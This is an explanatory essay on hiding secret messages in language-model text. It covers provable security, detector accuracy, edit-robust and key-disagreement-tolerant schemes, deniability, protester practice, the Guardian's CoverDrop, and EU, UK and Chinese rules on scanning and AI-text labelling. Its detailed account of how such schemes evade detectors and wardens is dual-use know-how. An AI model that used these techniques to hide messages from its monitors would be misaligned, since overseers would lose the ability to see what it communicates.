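The 2002 proof assumes that Alice's program can draw repeated, independent samples of ordinary communication perfectly. If the samples come from a person who rewrites a sentence until it gives the right bit, as in Anderson's scheme, the fifth attempt will be influenced by the first four, and a real warden would exploit that. In a longer journal version, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford proved that the ability to sample from ordinary communication is necessary for secure steganography. A language model meets part of this condition because it produces fresh samples on demand, but those samples may not resemble what people write.

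### What does "provably secure" cover?

Some methods called provably secure don't have a D of zero. In *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) report "nearly perfect security" for their method, ADG, which sorts the tokens at each step into groups of similar total probability and uses the message to choose a group. The groups are seldom exactly equal, and Yan and Murawaki object that ADG does not strictly keep the model's probabilities. The survey by Yan and colleagues lists six methods as provably secure but marks two of them, ADG and Meteor, as changing the probabilities. Arithmetic coding comes very close to the exact probabilities, but *STEALTH* (2026) classes it as not provably secure because it reuses random bits.

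Proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round, but careful rounding has little effect. *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2026) calculates that rounding in one part of its method shifts the probabilities of a text of up to 136 tokens by less than one part in 100 billion. If this rounding were the only difference between stegotexts and innocent texts, no test could flag stegotexts more often by a larger margin than that.

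Careless rounding can make Alice's text easy to detect, because it tends to eliminate unlikely tokens. Suppose rare tokens together have a probability of 1 per cent at each step and Alice's program never writes them. Only 0.7 per cent of innocent 500-token texts would lack them, so an observer who flagged every text of that length without rare tokens would catch all of Alice's and few others. The same applies to methods that discard unlikely tokens on purpose, as Lin and colleagues did, unless innocent users of the model discard them too. The proof holds only for a comparison with text from the same model under the same settings.

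Another gap is how the text ends. The proof in *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation* covers a fixed number of tokens and does not address the ending. According to Yan and colleagues, current programs usually stop as soon as they have hidden the whole message, which makes the text obviously unnatural. For example, an observer can notice a letter that breaks off mid-sentence without any statistical analysis.

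The largest gap is between text a model generates and text people write. In Pang and Bai's definition, as in most recent ones, the warden has to distinguish stegotext from text the model generates. Kaptchuk and colleagues state that Meteor's output is indistinguishable from honest model output, not from real communication. Yan and Murawaki split the problem into two distances, one from real communication to the model and one from the model to the stegotext, and the total is at most their sum. Steganographers have reduced the second distance to zero, but their proofs don't cover the first, which depends on how well the model imitates real communication.

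Xiang, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography*, give an example from Discop, a method that hides messages in a language model's output without changing the model's probabilities. In it, someone named Jeremy "explained why he starts making, he read my Medium Anon site". The sentence would not be suspicious as output from that model, but it would be very strange as a message from a friend.

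Cachin recognized this difficulty from the start. If the prisoners regularly sent each other random bits, a message encrypted with random bits would be perfectly secure under Cachin's definition, but no warden would let them send such bits. China's Great Firewall later blocked random-looking connections too. Cachin's definition can also account for outside knowledge, such as the news or the local weather. An observer who knows that it rained all week might doubt a letter that describes a picnic, even if a picnic was a likely topic under the model.

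### Does AI-written text make better cover?

Kaptchuk and colleagues answered the objection in part by pointing to places where model output was already normal in 2021, such as automated news articles and computer art. People could hide messages there immediately, and there should be more such places as more people post text written by models.

Suppose that some of the innocent posts on a platform come from the same model as Alice's, with the same settings and similar prompts, and that her method keeps the model's probabilities exactly. Any test that catches 95 per cent of her stegotexts must then also flag 95 per cent of those innocent posts. If they make up 20 per cent of all innocent posts, the observer wrongly flags at least 19 per cent of the total. Even if they make up only 1 per cent, he flags at least 0.95 per cent, about ten times the rate of the invented test that accused some 105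 innocent senders for every guilty one. A modest share of such posts is therefore enough to make mass screening of single posts impractical.

Alice and her neighbours may not use the same model. She probably runs an open model on her own computer, while they may paste in text from a commercial chatbot that writes differently. If the observer can tell the models apart, only posts from Alice's model count towards f. Researchers have tested most of these methods on GPT-2, but it would be a poor choice today because hardly anyone still has a reason to post its output.

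The cover also has to match the sender's usual writing. If someone who has written short, misspelt messages for years posts three polished paragraphs about gardening, those paragraphs stand out, however common such writing is elsewhere. The observer can influence f. If a government makes companies label AI-generated text, as China does, unlabelled text in a chatbot's style becomes more suspicious, though Alice could add the label herself.

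On balance, the spread of AI writing probably makes it harder for an observer who scans everybody to detect hidden messages. It helps much less against an observer who is already watching Alice and knows how she writes.

### What laboratory tests measure

Researchers have tested many detectors on text produced by these methods. The table gives results from two recent studies, in which random guessing would be right half the time.

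| Hiding method | Source of the test texts | Detectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADG | 10,000 sentences of web text as the starting point (Xiang and colleagues) | Three neural networks | 52–56% |
| Discop | Same | Same | 50–51% |
| CLstega | Same | Same | 50% |
| STEAD | 1,000 pairs each for film reviews and web text (Qi and colleagues) | Three neural networks | 49–51% |

The last row comes from Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who in *STEAD* compared their stegotexts with text that the same model wrote without a message. According to their proof, the two kinds of text are indistinguishable, so a result near 50 per cent is expected and mainly confirms that the program has no serious bugs. Two of the three detectors date from 2019, but a stronger detector wouldn't change the result if the proof is right.

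ADG's score is more surprising, because one of its texts in the study by Xiang and colleagues begins "As he said an project which is asked there was not". The detector gets barely more than half of such texts right, so its score doesn't show what a human reader would notice.

Other studies compare stegotexts with human writing. Yan and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which researchers collect sentences that people wrote and give a model their opening words to produce the stegotexts. A detector can then score well by learning to recognise machine-written text, without learning anything about hidden messages. On a platform where many people innocently post machine-written text, it would flag all of them. To show whether a detector can recognise hidden messages, a test also needs a third class of ordinary model output with no hidden messages.

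The texts used in this research are also old and narrow in range. Of the 60 detection methods in the survey, 46 used a collection of tweets from 2009, 43 used film reviews from 2011 and 31 used news articles from 2017. A detector trained on film reviews may do badly on family letters. Yan and colleagues name the lack of modern material as a limitation of the field.

Only five of the 60 methods can run on large language models. In one from 2024, Minhao Bai and colleagues gave ChatGPT a prompt with up to 32 labelled examples and asked whether a new sentence carried a hidden message. Another from the same year gave open models further training for the same task. A 2025 method for social media combines a language model with a store of common-sense facts to catch logical contradictions that the hiding process introduces.

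This last approach seems the most promising against exact methods. These methods leave no difference between stegotext and ordinary output for a language model to find, but the model can still detect that a post contradicts itself, the news or what the writer said last week. Such a detector tests whether a person meant what the text says, so it would also flag people who post a chatbot's answer without reading it.

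Nearly all these tests use equal numbers of innocent texts and stegotexts, which makes the detectors look better than they would in practice. On the imaginary platform where one message in 100,000 hides something, a detector that gets 95 per cent of each kind right would wrongly flag more than 5,000 innocent messages for every stegotext it caught. A program that labelled every message innocent would be 99.999 per cent accurate there but would detect no hidden messages.

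A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which errors a detector makes. An accuracy of 95 per cent could mean that it flags no innocent texts but misses a tenth of the stegotexts, or that it catches every stegotext but flags a tenth of the innocent texts, and an observer would value these two detectors very differently. Small samples also leave the false-positive rate uncertain. If a detector flags none of 1,000 innocent texts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, which would mean three million wrong flags on a billion messages. To show that a detector is good enough for screening at that scale, researchers would have to test it on at least hundreds of thousands of innocent texts from the platform where the observer means to use it.

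### Messages that survive editing

Most of the methods above fail if the observer edits the text, because a language model calculates each token's probabilities from all the tokens before it. If the observer replaces one word near the beginning, Bob's copy of the model gives different probabilities from there on, and Bob can't recover the rest of the message.

STEAD avoids this with a *diffusion language model*, which starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at each step, rather than writing from left to right. The blanks it fills in the same step don't depend on one another. STEAD hides the same few bits at every position in a step, provided that there are at least three positions and none is too predictable.

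At each position, Alice and Bob's key produces a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. To hide two bits, the program adds 0, ¼, ½ or ¾ to it, depending on the bits, wrapping around to 0 if the sum passes 1. It then writes the token whose stretch contains the result. Bob works out all four shifted numbers and sees which one leads to the token he received. The core of the security proof is that an evenly spread random number stays evenly spread after a shift, so every token comes up with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

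If the observer has changed some tokens in a group, Bob uses the result that most of the others give. He then restores the correct tokens before the next step so that the errors don't spread. At positions that carry no message, the key alone determines the token, so he can find and correct changes there too. If someone has inserted or deleted words, he looks for the missing tokens in nearby positions.

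In one experiment, Qi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms. Methods without protection against such changes failed almost completely, while STEAD recovered more than 80 per cent of the message correctly. This protection reduces how much a text can hide. STEAD hides between 33 and 84 bits per thousand tokens, so the Pershing message would take roughly 1,400 to 3,600 tokens and two to five minutes to encode.

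STEAD has not been shown to survive paraphrase. The main experiments replace at most 30 per cent of the words, and the proof covers only a limited share of substitutions, insertions and deletions. A program that rewrites every sentence would exceed that limit. Qi and colleagues assume that an observer such as an email provider would not go so far, because it would anger its users. This is reasonable for a commercial service, but doubtful for an observer who doesn't mind damaging harmless messages. A method that relies on keywords may do better, since a paraphrase usually keeps them. Yan and colleagues list a 2026 method of this kind designed to resist paraphrasing.

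### A text that nobody has changed

Xiang and colleagues take the opposite approach with CLstega, which leaves the text unchanged. Alice picks an existing text, such as a paragraph from a website. She hides the message in BERT, a language model Google designed to guess missing words.

Alice blanks out one word at a time and has BERT guess it. The position stands for 0 if BERT's first guess is the original word and 1 if it isn't. Where the result doesn't match her message, she trains BERT further until it does. For example, if BERT's first guess for "cheaper" is correct but she needs a 1, she trains the model to prefer its second choice in that sentence. Bob uses the key to find the right positions in the unchanged text, then reads the bits from the altered model's guesses. After enough training, he recovered all of them. The method hid about 0.42 bits per word when it used every suitable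 noun, verb and similar word, and about 0.95 when it used all types of word.

An observer cannot detect the message by inspecting the text, because the text contains no trace of it. The detectors in the table were certain to score 50 per cent, because they had to tell texts apart from identical copies.

But the message travels to Bob in the altered model, a file of several hundred megabytes that Alice can make only once she knows what she wants to say. Xiang and colleagues don't explain how she would get it to him. If she can send him such a file unnoticed, she could send the message by the same route. If she can't, the observer should examine the file, which he can compare with the public version of BERT. She might publish it online, where people share many altered models and an adjusted copy of BERT is not unusual. The model would then be the cover, and Alice would again have to ask whether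 it looks like the others.

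## Why do hidden channels fail in practice?

Like CLstega, some other methods need preparation before they can carry a first secret message. Yan and colleagues count 148 methods for hiding messages in text but find that the field still lacks ready-to-use software.

Confirmed cases of people under censorship using these methods are hard to find, but that proves little, because successful users go undetected. Most known cases involve spies and criminals, who usually hid data in pictures or computer files rather than prose. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, hid company files in a photograph of a sunset and emailed it to himself. The company had already found encrypted files on his computer and was monitoring it, and in January 2023 a court sentenced him to two years in prison. Cameron (2018) describes criminals who hide data-stealing software in banner ads, images and text messages.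 The evidence is weaker for al-Qaeda, which CNRS News, published by the French national research centre, mentions only as a suspected user.

Unlike the people in the confirmed cases, a dissident has to find a partner before using a hidden channel. Zheng was writing to himself, and a criminal who hides instructions for his own malware has written the program that reads them. A spy agency gives its agents the software and the key before they leave home.

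### The first key

A civil servant and a reporter who have never met can't agree on a secret key in person, as two friends could. Public-key encryption solves part of this problem. Bob publishes a key that can only lock messages and keeps the private key that unlocks them. In his paper on the prisoners, Anderson suggested that Alice could lock a message with Bob's public key and hide the result in her letter. Bob would have to try his private key on every letter that might contain a message, because nobody could tell him which one did.

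Alice must still fetch Bob's public key without drawing attention, and the warden can write to Bob too. Handling keys is also tedious. *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five journalists at the Guardian, the British newspaper. None of them liked PGP, a long-established program for encrypting email with public keys, and they used it very rarely. A frightened beginner is unlikely to master such a tool if even reporters whose job includes protecting sources avoid it.

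*Message In A Bottle* (2013) addressed the problem of making first contact by letting people leave hidden messages in any blog post, because censors were finding and blocking the limited number of entry points that other systems relied on. Whoever collects the messages has to check a great many blogs.

If Alice and Bob hide messages with a language model, they need the same prompt as well as the same key. If they always use one prompt, all Alice's texts will resemble one another. Yan and colleagues point out that changing it each time requires another secure channel to share the new prompts. *STEALTH* avoids this with a public rule. Alice comments on a news article, and the prompt is the article plus the comments so far, which Bob can also read. They still have to agree in advance on the rule and the length of the message.

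### Two computers that disagree

Bob's computer must also divide the text into the same tokens as Alice's. If her program writes "hel" and then "lo" but his reads "hello" as one token, his can no longer decode the message correctly. Yan and colleagues find that no existing remedy combines provable security with high capacity. One provably secure remedy can hide nothing if the model may choose from its entire vocabulary.

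Rounding causes even more trouble. Computers round after each step, so the order of a sum can affect the last digits. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different graphics cards add up a model's millions of terms in different orders and get slightly different probabilities. Even the same card can get different probabilities if Alice generates the text one token at a time and Bob checks it in a single pass.

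*STEALTH* measured the damage with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

| What Bob uses | Arithmetic coding | Discop | STEALTH, given enough text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and card, repeating Alice's steps one by one | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Same model and card, reading the text in one pass | 0% | about 1% | 100% |
| Same model, different card | 0% | 0% | 100% |
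| A smaller model of the same family | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A model of another family | not tested | not tested | 100% |

*Share of messages that Bob recovered.*

The probabilities differed by only about 1 per cent per token. But in the older methods, Bob works out each step from the one before, so one wrong step makes everything after it wrong. With arithmetic coding, he recovered at most seven correct bits before decoding went wrong.

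After some repairs to the software, doing every calculation in 64 bits made the two cards' results match. But a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters would then need 61 to 74 gigabytes of memory, and a warden with both versions of the model could eventually tell from Alice's comments that she was using the 64-bit one.

STEALTH instead tolerates disagreement between the two computers. For each possible next token, Alice's program uses the key to draw a random number from a distribution in which small values are the most common. It divides each number by the token's probability and writes the token with the lowest result. Suppose the sentence so far is "The parcel arrived on", with "Monday" at 0.30, "Tuesday" at 0.25, "Friday" at 0.25 and "time" at 0.20. If the random numbers are 0.9, 0.4, 1.1 and 1.6, the results are 3.0, 1.6, 4.4 and 8.0, so the program writes "Tuesday". If Bob's model gives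 "Tuesday" a probability of 0.24, its result is 1.7, which is still the lowest. The two computers pick different tokens only when the lowest results are close, and a mistake at one token doesn't affect the next. Each token's chance of being chosen equals its probability.

The program splits the message into four-bit pieces. Each piece, together with all those before it, helps determine the random numbers used in the draw for certain words. Bob tries all 16 possible values of the first piece and checks which would have made the words Alice wrote win. He keeps the best guesses, tries every value of the next piece with each of them, and continues to the end. He then uses a short check code to test whether the result is right. If Alice keeps writing, the program goes through the pieces again, so a longer text gives Bob more evidence.

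### Too little room

In these tests, each message was only 32 bits long, enough for six letters. If Bob had the same model as Alice, 240 tokens were always enough, even when his copy was compressed or ran on a different card. With a smaller model he needed up to 384 tokens, and with a model from another family up to 756, or about 570 words.

Alice doesn't know which model Bob uses unless he has told her, and her program can check only whether her own model could recover the message. When the program stopped writing soon after passing that check, receivers with smaller models recovered between 42 and 87.5 per cent of the messages, and those with a model from another family recovered between 12.5 and 90.5 per cent. She can write more to be safe, but she would need another channel to ask Bob whether he recovered the message.

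The security proof and the tests also assume a warden who reads but doesn't edit. The random numbers for each word depend on its position, counted in bytes from the beginning. If a website removes the extra space from a double space near the start, every later word shifts, and Bob has to guess by how much.

Longer messages use the text more efficiently, at about 0.4 bits per token. At that rate, the Pershing message would take about 300 tokens, or 225 words. A one-megabyte photograph of a leaked document would take 20 million tokens, or about 15 million words.

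A hidden message of 32 bits, about six letters, can pick one entry from a list of four billion, which is more than enough to specify a time and a place. But someone has to draw up the list and share it first, so this method suits people who already know each other.

### Envelopes and hard drives

Steganography doesn't hide that two people write to each other. MDWiki's *List of steganography techniques* mentions Velvalee Dickinson, who spied for Japan from New York during the Second World War and wrote to accommodation addresses, where someone collects mail on another person's behalf. Dickinson dealt in dolls, and her letters about dolls secretly described American warships. She signed them with her customers' names and gave their home addresses. In 1942 several letters to Buenos Aires were undeliverable, so the post office returned them to the customers, who had never seen them and handed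 them to the authorities.

Alice can hide whom she is writing to by posting in public online. In STEALTH's example, Bob reads the same page of comments as thousands of other people. But if the police already suspect Bob, they can list the articles he opened and look for anyone who keeps commenting on them.

A search of someone's home or phone can reveal everything at once. The Russian agents whom the FBI arrested in 2010 had hidden their messages in pictures. Years before the arrests, FBI agents had secretly searched one couple's home in New Jersey and photographed a piece of paper with a 27-character password on it. They used it to open the steganography program on the couple's disks and could then read the messages.

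A language model is harder to conceal than an ordinary program because it is so large. One with 8 billion parameters takes up about four gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per parameter. Plenty of people now run such models for fun, so having one is weak evidence, but the program that uses it to hide messages has no other use. Turkish courts treated use of the messaging app ByLock as close to proof of guilt.

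### Would the police believe a false key?

Calgacus hides one text in another, and a different prompt turns the same cover text, such as a boar recipe, into a different message. Norelli and Bronstein argue that this makes the method deniable even under coercion, because the sender could hand over a false prompt as the key. A false prompt usually yields a less probable message than the real one, but the sender could search in advance for a prompt that doesn't and memorise it.

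The argument assumes that the police have no idea what the message was about. If an informant has told them about a meeting on Friday, they won't believe the message was a love letter. The false message may also read oddly. One of the texts that Norelli and Bronstein produced from the protest against Caesar includes the sentence "He should in no way been killed."

More seriously, if Alice hands over any key, she admits that the recipe had a hidden message in it. Saltykov-Shchedrin could say that he had written a story about a fish, but Alice has to explain why she hid a love letter in a recipe for roast boar. Interrogators who have read about Calgacus also know that false keys exist. Alice can't prove that she has given them the real key, even when she has, so they have no reason to stop. Critics of disk encryption with hidden compartments have made the same objection for years. A sender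 may be safer with a method that allows only one key.

Two studies suggest that technical deniability offers little protection even in gentler settings. Both concern messaging apps such as Signal, which let a user deny having written a message because either party could have forged it. In *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?* (2023), Reitinger, Malkin and colleagues asked 1,200 people to judge such a denial in an imagined court case. A denial alone did not persuade them. They were much more likely to believe it if they had tried a tool for forging screenshots, or had only heard that one existed. An expert's statement that no cryptographic proof existed helped less. In *Real World Deniability in Messaging* (2023), Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan examined 140 Swiss court cases that used chat messages as evidence and found that none considered deniability.

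These studies tested denials of authorship rather than false keys, and neither involved police who threaten people. Still, the screenshot result suggests that listeners accept a denial when they can picture how the forgery happened. Few people can picture how a boar recipe could decode into any number of letters.

### What protesters in Hong Kong did

Albrecht, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests*, interviewed 11 participants in the protests against Hong Kong's extradition bill. The protesters feared arrest more than interception, because a seized phone exposes everyone in its owner's group chats.

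Most organised on Telegram, a messaging app that doesn't offer end-to-end encryption for group chats, although one of the protesters believed that users could switch it on. They valued other features. Telegram let people hide their phone numbers from one another, and group administrators could delete messages from everybody's phone. Signal has stronger encryption, but at the time it showed users' numbers to their contacts. (It has since added usernames.)

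The protesters divided their conversations by risk. Public groups had up to 50,000 members, and everyone assumed that the police were among them. People voted there on where to go next, because a decision that thousands carry out within minutes doesn't need to stay secret for long. Sensitive plans went to groups of five to 30 people, which usually admitted newcomers only after members had met them at protests, sometimes over several months. Members could have exchanged a first key in person at those meetings.

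Protesters also prepared for arrests. Some carried a separate phone and SIM card. Others scheduled a message before going out and cancelled it when they came home, so its arrival meant trouble. When someone disappeared, the administrators removed them from the group and deleted the group's messages. As Albrecht and colleagues note, this works only while the seized phone keeps accepting the commands, which becomes less likely as the police learn the trick. When the network failed on the street, protesters used hand signals. For example, two fingers moving like blades meant that the front line needed scissors.

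People chose tools as groups. One protester had tried to move friends to Signal, but they preferred the app they already knew. Another took up Telegram because everyone else had, and "had to conform to be in the group". Every member of a group would likewise have to agree to use a steganography program, which is slower and harder to use than Signal or Telegram.

The sample is small and may miss the most secretive protesters. The researchers approached more than 60 people, and some declined for fear of the new national security law. But the popularity of "airports", or commercial proxy services, in China suggests that people who bypass the Great Firewall favour convenience too.

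### A crowd of newspaper readers

The Guardian's Secure Messaging service avoids most of these problems because it is part of the newspaper's ordinary phone app, so every user of the app has the same software. The service opened to the public on 9 June 2025 and uses CoverDrop, a system that University of Cambridge researchers designed for a source's first contact with a journalist.

1. Every copy of the app regularly sends the newspaper an encrypted message of fixed length. Nearly all of these are dummies.
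2. When a source writes something, the app encrypts it for the chosen journalist and then again for a server on the newspaper's premises. It sends the result in place of the next dummy. The app supplies the keys, so the source never handles one.
3. The server collects a batch of messages, discards the dummies and shuffles the rest. It adds dummies of its own so that every batch has the same size, and then publishes the batch.
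4. The journalist's app downloads the whole batch and tries its key on every message. Only those meant for that journalist open. Replies come back in a similar way.

Someone watching the network sees the same traffic from a whistleblower as from a person checking the football scores. Someone who searches the phone finds an app that many people have, and its messaging screen shows the same two choices, "Get started" and "Check your message vault", whether or not the owner has ever used the messaging feature.

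This is encryption rather than steganography, since nobody disguises the messages as prose. Encryption was dangerous in Alice's town because so few of her neighbours used it, and CoverDrop makes all the neighbours use it automatically. The app had a million daily users in September 2025, according to *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in ‘much higher quality’ of tips* (Tobitt, 2026).

A message sent through the service can take up to an hour to arrive and disappears after 14 days, and a source can't attach documents. Journalists therefore use it for the first few exchanges and then move to Signal, a phone call or a meeting. The service offers little protection against spyware that records the screen, and the source has to trust the newspaper.

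Luke Hoyland, who leads the Guardian's investigations and reporting developers, told Tobitt that the tips were far better than those from any other channel and had led to front-page stories. Outsiders can't check this, because naming the stories could expose the sources. Hoyland also thinks that quite a lot of people, particularly in the United States, download the app to send a tip. This could endanger them, because an employer or government that can see who installed the app shortly before a leak can then narrow its suspects from a million readers to a much shorter list.

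The Guardian's app also hides sources less well in places where fewer people use it. It is most popular in Britain and Europe, and where a government blocks the newspaper or treats the app as a sign of disloyalty, a source has almost no other users to hide among. The Guardian has published the code so that other newsrooms can build the system into apps that local people already have, but as of March 2026 none was known to have done so.

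## What do laws require of messaging services and text generators?

A source can use the Guardian's service safely because nobody between the phone and the journalist can read the messages. Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal protect their users in a similar way with end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and the receiver's devices hold the keys. Lawmakers in the European Union and Britain have argued for years over whether such companies should search private messages for images of child sexual abuse. China and the EU have begun to require the makers of text generators to mark what their programs write, and the most durable way to mark plain text is to hide a message in it.

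### Scanning in the European Union

EU privacy law normally forbids messaging companies from inspecting what their users send. From 2021, a temporary exception let them look for child sexual abuse voluntarily. It lapsed on April 3, 2026, because the Parliament and the national governments could not agree on an extension. In July they adopted a replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which runs until April 3, 2028.

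The new exception allows scanning but does not require it. Companies may compare pictures with a database of known abuse images. They may also use classifiers to look for new abuse images, or for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. A staff member must confirm a new image or a suspected case of grooming before the company reports it, and companies must publish their false positive rates every year.

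Under the regulation, a tool that scans text may only detect patterns that point to abuse, and must be unable to "deduce the substance of the content". This seems to rule out a language model that could work out from the replies that "stroll" means a protest. The regulation also exempts any message to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to extend this exemption to a message still on the sender's phone that the app is about to encrypt.

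Permanent rules have been under negotiation since 2022, when the European Commission proposed orders that could force services to scan even encrypted messages. The negotiators have provisionally dropped encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). By early December 2026 they had not agreed on the rest. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reports that the governments want to let companies scan all their users voluntarily, while the Parliament would rather make them scan suspects. At least nine governments want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants to limit it to known images and to particular users whom a judge has approved in advance.

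### Britain's unused power

The British law goes further on paper. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual exploitation and abuse content, "whether communicated publicly or privately". For terrorism content, Ofcom can do this only where users have posted it publicly. If no suitable tool exists for finding child abuse content, Ofcom can also order a company to use its best endeavours to develop one.

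Before Ofcom can issue such a notice, it must get a report from an outside expert and warn the company. Any tool it orders a company to use must also meet accuracy standards, which the government published only in September 2026. By mid-November, Ofcom had not announced that any tool had met them (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). WhatsApp has said it would leave the UK rather than comply with a notice (Index on Censorship, 2025, *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable*).

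Ofcom's ordinary codes of practice are weaker because the Act bars it from using them to recommend automatic scanning of private messages or their metadata, as Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) explains. On November 16, 2026, Ofcom finished a new set of rules and said it had no power to regulate people's devices. For encrypted group chats, its guidance lets a platform judge the whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms, backed by a police report. Someone who knows the code explains what it means, so the platform does not have to read the messages.

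Indian rules require large messaging services to identify who first sent a message if a court or a government authority orders it in a serious case. Such an order could be worse for Alice than scanning, because hiding a message in a letter doesn't hide who sent the letter. Chinese law requires telecom and internet companies to help the security agencies with decryption.

### What a scanner on the phone can find

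A company that can't read messages on its servers could still check them on the user's device, before encryption. This is *client-side scanning*. To look for known pictures, it would work roughly like this:

1. The phone stores a list of *hashes*, short strings of numbers that a program computes from abuse images which investigators have already confirmed.
2. When the user attaches a picture, the phone computes its hash from the rough pattern of light and dark. A resized copy gives nearly the same numbers.
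3. If the hash is close enough to one on the list, the app blocks the picture or reports it.
4. Otherwise, the app encrypts the picture and sends it.

Apple announced a system of this kind in 2021 for photographs being uploaded to its cloud storage. Its staff would have looked at an account only after about 30 matches. Security researchers objected, and Apple shelved the plan in 2022. Hashes can find only pictures already catalogued. Finding new images or grooming requires classifiers, which make more mistakes. Ofcom said in November that it had high confidence only in tools that detect abuse images.

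Alice's letter about the weather would pass all these checks. The scanner runs inside the messaging app, and she hides her message with another program, perhaps on another computer, before she pastes the letter in. The scanner therefore has only the text the warden sees, without the key. To catch her, it would have to record what she types in every app on the phone, or report which programs she has installed.

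Client-side scanning mainly catches people who take no precautions. A picture is far too big to hide in prose, but a sender could encrypt an abuse image first, and the phone would find nothing on its list that resembles the encrypted file.

The best argument for scanning is that many people send abuse images without hiding them. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 20.5 million reports of suspected abuse in 2024, nearly all from companies that had looked at unencrypted material. Many reports concern the same images, so this is not a count of offenders, but it shows how much people send unhidden. A report can lead police to a child who is still being abused, and each new copy of an old image harms the person in it again. When the EU exception was about to lapse, the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about how the lapse would affect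 investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and has them removed, asks in *IWF response to Technology Notices consultation* for tools that block an image before it enters an encrypted chat.

Opponents of scanning object to what else a scanner could do. In a 2021 paper, *Bugs in our Pockets*, fourteen security researchers, including Ross Anderson, argued that client-side scanning is bulk interception spread across everybody's devices. The scanner checks images against a list of numbers, and a user can't tell whether an entry stands for an abuse image or a protest poster. As a safeguard, Apple proposed including only images that child-protection groups in at least two countries had listed. But a government that can order a company to scan can also order it to change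 the list. The scanner would also give criminals and foreign spies another way into the phone. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning, reports in the post *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against the EU plans in late 2026.

Supporters of scanning are right that it would catch careless offenders. Opponents are right that it would hardly touch those who hide their messages well, while everyone else would have a scanner on their phone. How bad that is depends on who controls the list of what the scanner looks for, so a reader in Copenhagen may reasonably judge it differently from a reader in Minsk.

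### Does the right to encrypt include a right to hide?

In 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered Telegram to provide the information needed to decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not do this for its end-to-end encrypted "secret chats" without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, challenged the order at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the judges unanimously found a violation of the right to respect for private life and correspondence. They held that requiring Telegram to decrypt such chats risked forcing it to weaken protection for all its users, which was disproportionate to the aim. Russia had by then left the European Convention on Human Rights, so the ruling had little effect there, but it guides courts in the 46 remaining member states, including Britain.

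Index on Censorship argues that a British notice that weakened encryption would break the rule in *Podchasov*. The British government could reply that a scanner on the phone leaves the encryption intact. The court has not ruled on such scanners, and the government would still have to overcome the judges' main concern, which was harm to users who are not under suspicion.

In a nonbinding 2015 report to the UN Human Rights Council, David Kaye, then special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued that encryption and anonymity give people the privacy they need to form and express opinions, especially under censorship. He concluded that states should not ban them outright or demand back doors, but that a court could order a particular person to decrypt something if this was necessary and proportionate.

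Neither text settles whether people may hide a message as well as encrypt it. Kaye defined encryption as turning a message into a form that only the intended recipient can read, but anyone can read a letter about the weather that has a message hidden in it. Still, his reasons for protecting encryption apply at least as strongly to hiding, since people whom the police would detain for using encryption have a greater need for privacy. The treaty his report relied on also protects expression through any "media of his choice", which lets the writer choose the form of the message.

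The reasoning in *Podchasov* applies less well to steganography. The court protected encryption partly because millions of innocent people depend on it. Banning a steganography program would harm very few innocent users, so a government could claim that the ban was narrow. The ruling would help more against a general measure, such as an order to paraphrase every message to remove hidden content, because that would alter everyone's messages.

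The ByLock judgment would probably help Alice more. It ruled against Türkiye for treating the use of an app as near-automatic proof of guilt, and the same objection would apply to a court that convicted her just for having a steganography program on her laptop.

### The duty to mark AI text

China has required labels on AI-generated material since September 1, 2025. A chatbot company must put a visible notice at the start, the end or a suitable point in the middle of a text. If the user downloads the text as a file, the company must also embed a label in the file's data containing its name or code and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage but don't require companies to add a watermark. Platforms must look for the embedded labels and tell readers when they find one. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label, or supply tools for doing so. Xinhua, citing the regulator,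 reports that the country's main chatbots have stepped up their compliance.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that a machine made it. The marks must be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". Systems that only help with routine editing are exempt, but the Act's general exemption for open-source software does not apply. Those who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also say that a machine wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

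The article took effect on August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave the makers of systems already on the market until December 2 to add machine-readable marks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and its drafts combined digitally signed information in the file with an invisible watermark. When somebody copies plain text into an email, the signed information is left behind, so marking the text depends mostly on the watermark.

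### How a text watermark works

One kind of watermark changes how likely a model is to choose certain words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland, describes a program that uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, with a new division for each token. The program then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely.

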